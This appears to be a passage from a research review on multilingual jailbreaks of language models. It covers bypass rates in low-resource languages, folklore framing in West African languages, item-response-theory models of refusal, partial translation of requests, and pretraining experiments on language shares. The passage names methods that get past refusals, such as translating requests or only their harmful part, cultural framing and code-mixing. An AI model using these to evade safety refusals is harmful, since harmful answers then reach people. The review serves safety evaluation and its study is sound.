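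A bypass rate above zero is not enough to show that language has an effect. If a model's responses vary between attempts, it would give harmful answers to some requests on a second attempt in English after refusing them on the first. Researchers could measure this by repeating the English test. They could also test a few high-resource languages, such as French or German, to estimate how much of the rate comes from translation in general. Without these languages, they cannot compare bypass rates between high- and low-resource languages.

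Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all ten models. According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families, both spoken in Africa, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the unsafe rate were 30% in the Indo-European languages, it would be about 41% to 45% in the other two families. A language's usual word order made no meaningful difference.

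Faulty translation may explain part of this pattern. Welo Data says it translated the requests by machine and had people check samples. Machine translation systems, like the tested models, learn from text, so they tend to do worst in the languages those models know least well. Migone reports that the order of the language families is confounded with degenerate translations, which are too broken to convey the request properly.

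The differences between models are harder to attribute to translation, since the models received identical translations. Some language families were riskier for one model than for another, even after all of Migone's controls. Something in the models themselves probably contributed, such as their pretraining data, safety training or both.

The models' ranking by bypass rate depended on how the rate was calculated. Migone used three methods, which differed in how they applied the condition that the English answer was safe. All three estimate the same quantity from the same responses, but nine of the ten models changed rank across them.

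An invented example shows how the choice of requests can change which model looks safer. Out of 100 requests, model A refuses 95 in English and answers 30 of those harmfully in translation, a bypass rate of 32%. Model B refuses only 60 in English and answers 15 of those harmfully in translation, a rate of 25%. Suppose A also refused all 60 of B's requests in English and answered only 12 of them harmfully in translation. On those 60 requests, A's rate is 20%, lower than B's 25%. A's overall rate is higher because it includes 35 harder requests that B had already answered harmfully in English.

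### Requests written in West African languages

Researchers can avoid translation errors by writing the requests directly in each language. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, did this in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The test paired 14 requests in each language with English ones that had the same harmful aim. Faruna gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and defined lost refusal as

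lost refusal in language L = 1 − (refusal rate in L ÷ refusal rate in English)

A value of 0 means that the model refuses as often in the other language as in English, and 1 means that it never refuses in the other language. The values Faruna reports are the English refusal rate minus the rate in the other language, as the table shows, so they do not follow this formula.

| Language | Refusal rate | Reported lost refusal | Value from the formula |
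|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The correction makes every loss slightly larger but doesn't change their order. With 14 requests, each one accounts for about 7 percentage points, so only about three requests separate Yoruba from Igala, too few to rank the languages.

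The English requests were direct, while those in West African languages had a cultural framing, such as folklore or a historical drama. Such framing can get past a model's refusals in any language. Faruna argues that language was the main factor, but the study cannot separate the effects of language and framing because it did not test the same framing in English or direct requests in the West African languages.

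The grading adds further uncertainty because it could have undercounted or overcounted refusals. A program looked for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could have missed a refusal written in Yoruba. It also treated responses under 20 words as likely refusals, although some may have been short harmful answers or nonsense. It counted all other responses as compliance, even if they contained nothing harmful. These problems may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to lose more than a third of its refusals in Yoruba, while Anyanwu and colleagues found no such loss in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

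### Proxies for language share

None of these studies had the pretraining language shares for every model it tested, so they used substitutes. Deng and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, and *All Languages Matter* used the shares in GPT-3's pretraining data. Yong and colleagues used an existing classification of languages by available data. Faruna compared languages by how often they appear online and in research datasets, and Welo Data inferred differences in available data from the results for language families.

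A language's share of a web crawl is the same for every model, so it cannot explain why two models differ in that language. In the joint test of two models, their results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. The developers may have filtered and sampled the web text differently, bought or commissioned other text, or included different safety examples.

Random errors in a proxy for language share usually make the correlation between language share and harmful answers look weaker than it is. The loose fit between GPT-3's shares and ChatGPT's unsafe rates therefore does not show that language share matters little. The errors may not be random, though. If a developer adds extra text and safety examples in the languages of its largest markets, those languages will be safer than their web shares predict, and the reason can't be determined from the proxy alone.

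Even exact shares of pretraining data would not show how well a model had learned each language. Researchers can measure that directly with harmless tasks, but they cannot measure safety coverage from outside in the same way.

### Why the correlation fits both explanations

A language with little pretraining text usually has few safety examples too. *RefusEU* cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Developers' private data may cover more languages, but developers have reason to start with languages that have many users and translators, and these also tend to have the most text.

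The problem is easiest to see in a simple linear model. Let H be the harmful-answer rate in a language, P the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text in it and S the logarithm of the number of safety examples. Suppose that

H = h − b × P − g × S

where h is a constant, b is the effect of pretraining text and g the effect of safety examples. If safety examples increase in step with text across languages, so that S = k × P, then

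H = h − (b + g × k) × P

A comparison of languages gives an estimate of b + g × k, but not of b or g separately. Suppose the harmful-answer rate falls by 10 points with each tenfold increase in text, and the number of safety examples also increases tenfold (k = 1). Pretraining text might account for all 10 points, or safety examples might, or each might account for 5. A test of released models would give the same results in all three cases. But if a developer increased the amount of Zulu text tenfold without adding safety examples, the rate in Zulu would fall by 10 points in the first case, stay the same in the second, and fall by 5 in the third.

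Testing more languages would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise, but would not separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the number of safety examples. To separate them, researchers need figures for both in languages where the two do not increase together. This model also simplifies the real relation, because the two effects may not be additive.

Researchers have used similar rankings of languages to support different explanations. *All Languages Matter* links the high unsafe rates in Bengali and Hindi to their small shares of the pretraining data. Faruna links the low refusal rate in Igala to a lack of safety training data, but the evidence is that Igala has little text online and rarely appears in research datasets, which would also suggest that Igala is scarce in the pretraining data.

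## Statistical separation of language difficulty from safety

A model's harmful-answer rate depends on how readily it refuses, how hard the requests are to refuse, and how translation changes them. Researchers can estimate these factors separately if many models respond to the same requests in many languages. Zhang and colleagues did this with item response theory, a family of statistical models used to score exams. They found that some models are least safe in English. The method cannot show whether a gap between languages comes from pretraining or from safety training.

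### Item response theory

Suppose that two students each answer eight out of ten questions correctly, one on an easy exam and the other on a hard one. Their scores are the same, but their abilities probably are not. Item response theory estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the full record of who answered what correctly. In the simplest version,

P(correct) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

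where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% for a student one unit above the difficulty and 27% for a student one unit below.

Some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others. A common extension therefore multiplies the difference by a number for each question, called its discrimination. At a discrimination of 2, the same two students have chances of 88% and 12%.

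### A model of safe responses

In Zhang and colleagues' version, language models take the place of students, harmful requests take the place of questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. For request i, model j and language L,

P(safe) = sigmoid(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Symbol | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α_i | Request | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |
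| θ_j | Model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ_jL | Model and language | How much safer this model is in this language (negative if less safe) |
| β_i | Request | How hard it is to respond safely to the request |
| γ_L | Language | The difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every model |
| τ_iL | Request and language | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |

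English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English.

Suppose that a request has α = 2 and β = −0.5, and that a model has θ = 1.3. In English, the probability of a safe response is sigmoid(2 × [1.3 + 0.5]) = sigmoid(3.6), or 97%. Now suppose that in Swahili γ is 0.4, this model's δ is −0.3 and this request's τ is 0.6. Then

P(safe) = sigmoid(2 × [(1.3 − 0.3) − (−0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)]) = sigmoid(1.0)

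which is 73%. With τ alone set to zero, the probability would be 90%, and with γ and δ set to zero instead, it would be 92%. Either part alone costs only 6 or 7 points, but together they cost 24, because the terms add up inside the brackets and not in the final probability.

Zhang and colleagues describe θ as a measure of safety that does not depend on language. But only θ, α and β affect the results in English, so θ is closer to a measure of the model's safety in English. When they used each of the other nine languages as the reference instead, the ranking of models by θ stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The list of the 100 request-language pairs with the highest τ changed more, and two such lists typically shared about 55 pairs.

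### Anchor requests and the sparsity prior

The responses alone cannot separate γ from τ. If γ for a language rises by some amount and every τ in that language falls by the same amount, all the probabilities stay as they were. Test designers have the same problem when they compare groups of students. A question may be unfair to one group, or the group may have a lower ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of methods for this problem, illustrate it with five questions. Applied to five requests in Bengali, their numbers give two readings:

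| | γ | τ for requests 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Second reading | 0.8 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0.0 |

In the first reading, Bengali has no general effect and two requests are unusually hard. In the second, Bengali makes every request harder, but four requests are less affected than the fifth. Both readings predict the same responses, so collecting more responses would not show which reading is correct.

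One solution is to choose anchors, which are requests that the researchers assume have a τ of about zero. Choosing request 1 as the anchor leads to the first reading, while mistakenly choosing request 5 leads to the second.

Zhang and colleagues used 40 of the 315 requests as anchors. Standard methods of finding anchors failed because almost no request behaved the same way in all ten languages, so they chose the requests whose curves differed least between languages on average. These were still not true anchors. In a separate check, they behaved differently from English in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other requests.

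They also used a sparsity prior called the horseshoe prior. A prior specifies which values are likely before considering the data. The horseshoe prior makes it likely that most values of τ are close to zero but allows a few to be very large. It therefore favours the first reading, which has three zeros, over the second, which has one.

This works only if request-specific gaps are uncommon. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) studied a related rule, which picks the reading with the smallest total of absolute gaps. Here it picks the first reading, whose total is 1.4, over the second, whose total is 2.6. They showed that the rule picks the right reading if all questions have the same discrimination and more than half of them have no gap.

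Zhang and colleagues tested their method of choosing anchors on simulated data, where they knew the true gaps. When half of the requests had gaps, evenly split between harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors had a gap. When all the gaps made requests harder, 60% of the anchors had one, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture of gaps like the one they had estimated from real responses, 27% of the anchors had one.

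Translation could plausibly make half of the requests in a low-resource language such as Javanese sound less harmful, and the method could then wrongly attribute much of that effect to the language's general difficulty. Request-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. The value of τ was larger than the size of the language's γ for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

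### Results for 61 configurations

The study covered 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues ran most of them at several randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration responded ten times to every MultiJail request in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses. Two configurations of the same model differed by only 0.044 in θ on average, about a tenth of the difference between configurations of different models. The 61 configurations therefore provide much less independent evidence than 61 models would.

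Models that refused one type of harmful request well tended to refuse other types well too, which supports using a single θ for each model. The gaps for individual requests were much less regular. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variance in τ. The highest τ values were mostly for theft, fraud and weapons, while abstract topics such as discrimination tended to have lower values.

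In Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, a model was also more likely to respond safely to a request on some attempts and unsafely on others. This matters because a user can ask more than once. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in each of two languages. In the first, it always answers the same 10% of requests and never answers the rest. In the second, it answers every request 10% of the time. After ten attempts at each request, a user would have a harmful answer to 10% of the requests in the first language and 65% in the second.

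Variable responses fit both explanations of the refusal gap. The model may recognise the harm only sometimes, or it may recognise the harm but have learned only a weak tendency to refuse in that language.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the statistical model predicted the safety of responses left out of the data used to fit it. Their measure was the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. When they left out a whole language, the statistical model scored 0.875. The model and the request must therefore determine much of whether a response is safe, whatever the language. When they left out all the models from one developer, the statistical model scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from a simple table of how often other models responded safely to each request in each language.

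### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any other language. Chance alone would produce about six. The pattern held when only one configuration per model was counted, with 6 of 16 least safe in English. Changing the reference language left the count among all 61 configurations between 19 and 22.

The reversal was large in xAI's Grok models. Across 16 configurations, they gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the eight configurations that answered without a reasoning step, where the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the eight that reasoned first, they were 10.0% and 6.8%.

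English usually has by far the largest share of the pretraining data and the most safety examples. If less data always led to less refusal, every model would be safest in English. The reversal therefore rules out such a universal rule for both pretraining text and safety examples. Data may still have an effect that other factors can outweigh. For example, developers may have trained some models harder to be helpful in English, or a model may write more usable harmful answers in its best language. Zhang and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for the reversal.

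Part of the reversal could come from the test itself. People wrote the MultiJail requests in English, and slang or cultural references may lose their effect in translation. Zhang and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because they also found the reversal with XSafety, whose developers translated it differently. But XSafety also consists mostly of translations from English, so it could have the same problem. A better argument is that all the models received the same translations and only some showed the reversal.

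The grader may also have missed more harm in some languages. On samples of 30 responses per language, its average kappa with two human graders was 0.96 in English and 0.73 in Bengali. The grader would need to have missed more than 40% of the harmful answers in Bengali to account for the whole difference in the Grok models.

### Checking for incomprehension

A low harmful-answer rate in Bengali could mean that the Grok models did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check the Grok responses for signs of this, such as a statement that the model could not read the language or a response unrelated to the request. They then removed those responses and the requests that xAI's service had blocked, and recalculated the rates. All figures are percentages.

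| Language | Harmful-answer rate | Responses showing incomprehension | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

Across the three low-resource languages, 2.2% of responses showed incomprehension. The models would have had to misunderstand about 44% of the Bengali requests for incomprehension to explain the whole difference between Bengali and English. Javanese, which has the least text of the three, had the highest rate, so less data may still have had some effect within this group.

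The audit detects only obvious failures. It counted every refusal and every attempt to engage with the content as a sign of understanding. A model that refused because it saw an alarming word, or that gave harmless advice because it misread the request, would have passed.

Researchers find more misunderstanding when they ask models directly what a request is for. The larger and commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested could state the goal of between 60.1% and 94.7% of requests across four lower-resource languages. In their audit of the commercial models' non-harmful answers, 90.9% of the English answers were refusals and 5.5% were failures to produce a usable answer, compared with 65.6% and 27.8% in Igbo. The models and most of the languages differ from those behind the 2.2% figure, but the results suggest that 2.2% is a lower limit on incomprehension.

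Researchers can also use harmless requests as a control. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested how models respond to harmful spoken requests and matching harmless ones. When the speaker mixed two languages, the models complied with fewer harmless requests (55.7%, down from 70.9%), and off-topic or evasive responses to them rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. But the harmful-answer rate rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. If the models had only become worse at understanding, they should have given fewer harmful answers too. This control cannot rule out that the models understood some requests well enough to answer but not well enough to notice the harm.

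### Translation quality

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with several measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly lower τ (rank correlation about −0.10), so quality explained about 1% of the variance. Native speakers rated the 945 requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the correlation between τ and their ratings was only −0.01.

A few bad translations had large effects. Among the 50 highest values of τ for requests rated by native speakers, Zhang and colleagues found six serious mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and "drugs" had become "medicine". Such errors hide the harm, so a model is less likely to refuse.

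Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found instead that better translations into African languages led to more harmful answers. The two results are compatible because a mistranslation can either make a request sound innocent, so that a model is more likely to respond, or garble it so badly that no useful answer is possible. If both happen in the same data, the effects partly cancel out, and the overall correlation is small even though translation quality affects the responses to many individual requests.

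The 1% figure has two other limits. Native speakers rated 89% of the translations as good or excellent, so there was little variation in quality to detect. More importantly, τ leaves out anything that affects a whole language. If all the Javanese translations sounded equally stilted, the effect would be counted in γ, and translation quality would appear to explain nothing.

Other researchers have also found a limited role for translation. Nawal and colleagues measured how often models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request. The rate was 27.5 points higher in Igbo than in English, and still 23.3 points higher when they kept only the requests that passed their strictest translation check. Yoon and colleagues argue that translation does not plausibly explain the language differences they found, because the best and worst languages differed by only 0.06 on an automatic translation quality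 score. That comparison is weaker because translation quality and safety are measured in different units.

Even an accurate translation can change how people perceive a request. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a possible cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. Some requests also seemed less threatening or more formal in translation.

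### Why γ and δ do not identify the cause

Zhang and colleagues describe γ as the difficulty of processing a language, but they estimated it only from safe and unsafe responses, not from harmless tasks that would measure competence. If the models processed Swahili perfectly but their training data contained no refusals in it, γ for Swahili could still be high.

The total effect of language L on model j is δ_jL − γ_L. Like a simple comparison of harmful-answer rates, this total combines the effects of scarce pretraining text and scarce safety examples, because both can affect every request in the language. A model that saw little Swahili text and a model that saw few Swahili refusals could therefore have the same estimates.

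The division between γ and δ doesn't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of safety training either. In principle, γ contains what all models have in common in a language, and δ what is particular to one model. If one model is unusually safe in Swahili, its developer may have collected more Swahili text or hired Swahili speakers to write refusals. If every developer neglected Swahili in both stages of training, both kinds of neglect would be in γ. The average δ outside English was also about −0.26 rather than zero, so some of what the models have in common ended up in δ.

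Good predictions cannot separate language difficulty from safety, because the competing explanations predict the same responses. Researchers would need to know the language shares in each model's training data, which are unknown.

### Translating only part of a request

All the tests described so far translated whole requests. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) translated only parts of them. It divided each of 190 harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, such as "exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system". It then put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish and kept the words linking them in English.

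The main comparison was between translating only the instruction and translating only the harmful content into the same language. Both versions use the same request, model and pair of languages, and differ only in which part is not in English. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for Spanish.

| Model | All in English | Only the instruction in Spanish | Only the harmful content in Spanish |
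|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 22.6 |

For Gemini and Mistral, translating the instruction made almost no difference, while translating the harmful content at least doubled the rate. Refusals changed in the opposite direction. Mistral refused 13.7 points more often when the Spanish part was the instruction than when it was the harmful content. The difference was 5.3 points for both Gemini and DeepSeek, but neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In Chinese, the difference was 5.3 points for Gemini, 2.6 for Mistral and about zero for DeepSeek.

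A single γ for each language cannot describe this pattern, because the effect depends on which words of the request are in that language. The pattern suggests that refusal depends on the wording of the harmful content. However, the harmful content was longer than the instruction, averaging 14.3 characters against 5.3 in the Chinese translations. Translating it therefore put more foreign text into the request, and the amount of text may matter as well as its role.

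Misunderstanding probably does not explain the difference in refusals. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to identify both parts of each request, and it succeeded for 70.4%. Among the requests where it identified both parts in both versions, the difference was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3.

Chinese and Spanish both have a great deal of text online, so weak refusal is not limited to languages with little data. But the study by Zhou and colleagues cannot show why refusal was weaker, because they neither measured nor changed the languages in any model's training data. They call pretraining coverage and safety coverage distinct, untested explanations, and write that testing them requires information on training data by language and controlled comparisons of both kinds of coverage.

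## Pretraining experiments on language share and competence

Researchers who pretrain their own models can set the language shares instead of guessing them. Five recent studies did this and measured how competence changed, and a sixth varied the shares of different kinds of English text. None of the six tested refusal, only how well models predicted text or did harmless tasks. They still matter for refusal studies because they show how changing a language's share affects a model. The same share can produce quite different levels of competence, depending on the number of tokens, how often the text repeats, model size and the other languages in the mixture.

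The main measure in all six is prediction loss on text the model did not see in training. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. If the loss rises by 0.1, the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 10% lower.

### English from 0% to 100%

Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages. They varied the share of English from 0% to 100% when they kept the total number of tokens fixed, and up to 60% when they kept the amount of non-English text fixed.

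When the total amount of text was fixed, the average loss in the other languages stayed about the same up to 40% English and got worse at 50% and above. When the amount of non-English text was fixed, the loss hardly changed even at 60% English. This held for both model sizes.

Swahili illustrates the difference between the two series. The last row of the table assumes that the non-English text had the same mix of languages in both series.

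| Series | English share | Total tokens (billions) | Swahili tokens (billions) | Swahili share | Average non-English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0% | Baseline |
| Fixed total | 60% | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4% | Worse |
| Fixed non-English text | 60% | 225 | 1.0 | 0.4% | About the same |

The two models with 60% English have the same Swahili share, but only the one trained on less non-English text got worse. This supports the assumption behind the crossed experiment proposed earlier, that a model's command of a language depends more on the number of training tokens in that language than on the language's share of the data.

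The comparison has two weaknesses. The model with 225 billion tokens also trained for more than twice as long, so the extra English may have improved performance in the other languages enough to offset some of the harm from their smaller share. An average over 29 languages can also hide a decline in one of them. Haitian Creole had 0.69 billion tokens in the mixture without English and 0.41 billion at 40% English, where the average loss was still stable.

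In the fixed-total series, loss in other languages rose once English made up 50% of the data, but average scores on multilingual tests did not fall. The models may have been too weak for these tests to detect a small decline. In a later experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 38% in English on a reading test and 31% on a general knowledge test. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

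English itself improved on both measures as its share grew, so replacing English text with text in other languages does weaken a model's English.

### From 25 to 400 languages

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether the curse of multilinguality appears as the number of languages grows. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, always including 40 billion tokens of English. The rest came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 most common other languages in a web dataset, either in their natural proportions or with temperature sampling at τ = 3.3. The table shows how the models performed in English.

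| Other languages | Loss, natural proportions | Loss, temperature sampling | Benchmark score, natural proportions | Benchmark score, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

With natural proportions, going from 25 to 400 languages barely reduced performance in English or in the languages already included. But the new languages added very little text. In the 400-language mixture, the 25 most common languages still had 55 of the 60 billion non-English tokens, and the 200 rarest had about 10 million combined. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a model has to learn 400 languages well.

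Temperature sampling gave those 200 languages about 7.6 billion tokens and cut the top 25 to 22 billion. Loss in the languages already included then rose by up to about 0.1, but it rose less when the researchers kept the number of tokens in those languages constant at each step. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages is not the main cause of the curse. They blame the model's limited capacity and the poor quality of much rare-language text, which temperature sampling repeats or draws on more heavily.

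Loss and benchmark results are inconsistent here too. With 25 other languages, the two sampling methods produced almost the same English loss, but the benchmark scores differ by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each. On a story-completion test, the scores were 75.1% and 63.6%. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English does better under natural proportions because the data then includes more text in related languages such as German and French. That would explain the scores, but it should have lowered the loss as well. A refusal study that matched models by loss alone would treat these two as equally competent in English.

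Related languages can even give a model some ability in a language missing from its data. In another experiment, the researchers removed English from the data and varied the share that came from common languages. Loss on English text fell as that share grew. For Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic, English and Russian helped about equally as the main companion language when it made up at most half of the data. Above half, when the smaller languages had little text of their own, Russian helped slightly more. Combining English and Russian worked better than using either alone.

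### Scaling laws with transfer between languages

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and then use to predict the loss of a run they have not done. The usual form is

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and A, B, α and β are constants found by fitting. In a multilingual model, D is ambiguous, because a Catalan token helps with Catalan more than a Chinese one does.

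*ATLAS*, which is based on 774 training runs, replaces D with an effective number of tokens:

effective tokens = own tokens + [sum of τ_i × tokens in language i] + τ_other × all remaining tokens

Here τ_i is the value of a token in language i relative to a token in the target language, and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. If τ_i is 0.2 for Spanish when the target is Catalan, 10 billion Spanish tokens count as 2 billion Catalan tokens. The law also gives less weight to repeated text.

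These extra terms greatly improved the predictions, which shows that a language's own token count is not enough to predict how well a model will learn it. A version that used only a language's own tokens explained 70% of the variation in loss among randomly chosen test runs, and for the largest models it did worse than guessing the average. With the tokens of all other languages added, the law explained 98% of the variation among the random test runs and 89% among the largest models. Separate values of τ for individual languages were also needed to predict new language mixtures, and they raised the variation explained there from 66% to 82%.

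To measure transfer between two languages, the researchers trained a model on equal amounts of both and counted how many tokens it needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the other language neither helped nor interfered, the model would need 84 billion tokens in total. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages, and languages with the same script tended to interfere less with each other. How much language A helped B had almost no correlation with how much B helped A. The researchers measured only a minority of the pairs directly and estimated the rest from experiments that used less compute.

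For the curse of multilinguality, *ATLAS* uses a simpler law for K languages with equal shares:

L = E + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^(−0.04) ÷ D^β

where D is now the number of tokens per language. The positive exponent means that more languages need a larger model. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help.

The law predicts that a developer can quadruple the number of languages without a loss in quality by making the model 1.4 times as large and the total data 2.74 times as large. Applied to a 2-billion-parameter model with ten languages, this gives:

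| | 10 languages | 40 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Total tokens | 100 billion | 274 billion |
| Tokens per language | 10 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Share of each language | 10% | 2.5% |
| Predicted loss in the original languages | Baseline | Same |

Each original language loses three-quarters of its share and about a third of its tokens, but the predicted competence does not change. The prediction does not account for repetition and is for an average language, so competence in a particular language could still fall.

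Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, found that, in a typical case, restoring the average loss after adding languages still left many of the original languages worse off. They studied models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few for each token. When they increased the number of languages from 12 to 200 while keeping the tokens per language constant, the loss in the original 12 rose. With 32 experts, this rise was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model with about the same computation per token. "Model size" therefore has to include both the number of parameters a model stores and the number it uses for each token.

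Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, build transfer into the law differently. They multiply the usual formula by a factor that depends on the shares:

loss in language j = (E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β) × Θ^(−γ)

Θ = sum of (share of language i × value of language i for language j)

D is again the total number of tokens. The values run from 0 to 1, and the most helpful language, normally j itself, gets 1. They come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. In this case, the Shapley value is the average reduction in loss from adding language i to each possible group of the other languages. With ten languages, an exact calculation would require training 1,023 models, so Cao and colleagues estimate the values from a single training run.

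One of their experiments shows that a model's loss in one language can depend on which other languages are in its training data. They trained two models of the same size, each on 100 billion tokens, half of them Chinese. In one, 49.5% of the data was Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and in the other these shares were reversed. The model with more Japanese had a lower loss in Chinese, which the researchers attribute to the vocabulary that Japanese and Chinese have in common.

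In an example with invented values, Japanese has a value of 0.4 for Chinese and Spanish has a value of 0.2. Θ is then 0.5 + 0.495 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.601 in the Spanish mixture and 0.699 in the Japanese one. With γ = 0.1, the predicted Chinese loss is 1.5% lower in the Japanese mixture.

The best mixture also depends on the measure of competence. The law's recommended mixture for the lowest total loss across ten languages was 26.0% English and only 1.5% each of French and Spanish. Its recommended mixture for the highest average score in five languages on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, was 95.7% English. That mixture scored 35.6%, slightly above the 34.3% for equal shares. Within any one language, lower loss went with higher scores. The high English share probably produced a higher average because gains in English outweighed declines in the other four languages,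 so it would be a poor guide for anyone interested in those languages.

### Repeating scarce text

These examples assume that a developer can always find more text. For a scarce language, a larger share soon means repeating the same documents. The number of passes through them is

passes = share × total tokens ÷ distinct tokens

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this in more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion distinct tokens and mixed it with English text that was never repeated. When the German share was high, the loss on German first fell, then rose as the model began to memorise the documents. The number of passes over the German data determined when the loss began to rise, so a share that was harmless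 with 1 billion distinct tokens could be harmful with 50 million.

Muennighoff and colleagues had found that when the whole dataset is repeated, training on it for about four passes is nearly as good as training on new text. With fresh English in the mixture, the best number of passes through the German text rose to between 15 and 20. Tests with French and Swahili gave similar results. Larger models began to memorise sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller ones.

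The best German share changed much more with model size than the best number of passes over the German data. With 50 million distinct German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. The researchers trained models on about 100 tokens per parameter, or roughly 10 billion and 54 billion tokens in total for these two. If the best shares refer to the full runs, both models saw about 1 billion German tokens, or 19 to 20 passes. The best share fell by four-fifths mainly because the larger model was trained on over five times as many tokens.

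To predict such results, Sedova and colleagues count repeated text at a declining value. After r passes, the text is worth

1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c))

times its distinct tokens, where c is a fitted constant. If c were 10, 4 passes would be worth 3.6 times the distinct text, 20 passes 9.5 times and 40 passes 10.8 times. Doubling the share to go from 20 passes to 40 would then add little German while removing a lot of English. For models of the same size, their law explained 95% of the variation in German loss later in training, compared with 78% for a law that ignored repetition. It was less reliable for a model larger than any used to fit it, at 65% against 59%.

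Repetition also explains why small experiments can lead developers to choose the wrong share. Suppose a developer has 100 million distinct tokens in a language and plans to train on 16 billion tokens in total. A 10% share would mean 16 passes over the text in that language. To save money, the developer first tries the same share in a run of 1 billion tokens, which needs only one pass. This trial cannot show any harm from repetition, so the developer will tend to choose too large a share. The developer can avoid this by also reducing the scarce text to 6.25 million distinct tokens, so that the trial makes 16 passes too.

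*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) tested this solution with English data, mixing a small set of Wikipedia articles or medical abstracts with web text. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model and the Wikipedia articles, the best share estimated from a trial with a sixteenth of the full run's tokens was off by 85 percentage points. Matching the repetition reduced the error to 10 points. For the smallest model, however, matching repetition in a single trial made the prediction worse. Several unmatched trials of increasing length could also give accurate predictions, but the most accurate set used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

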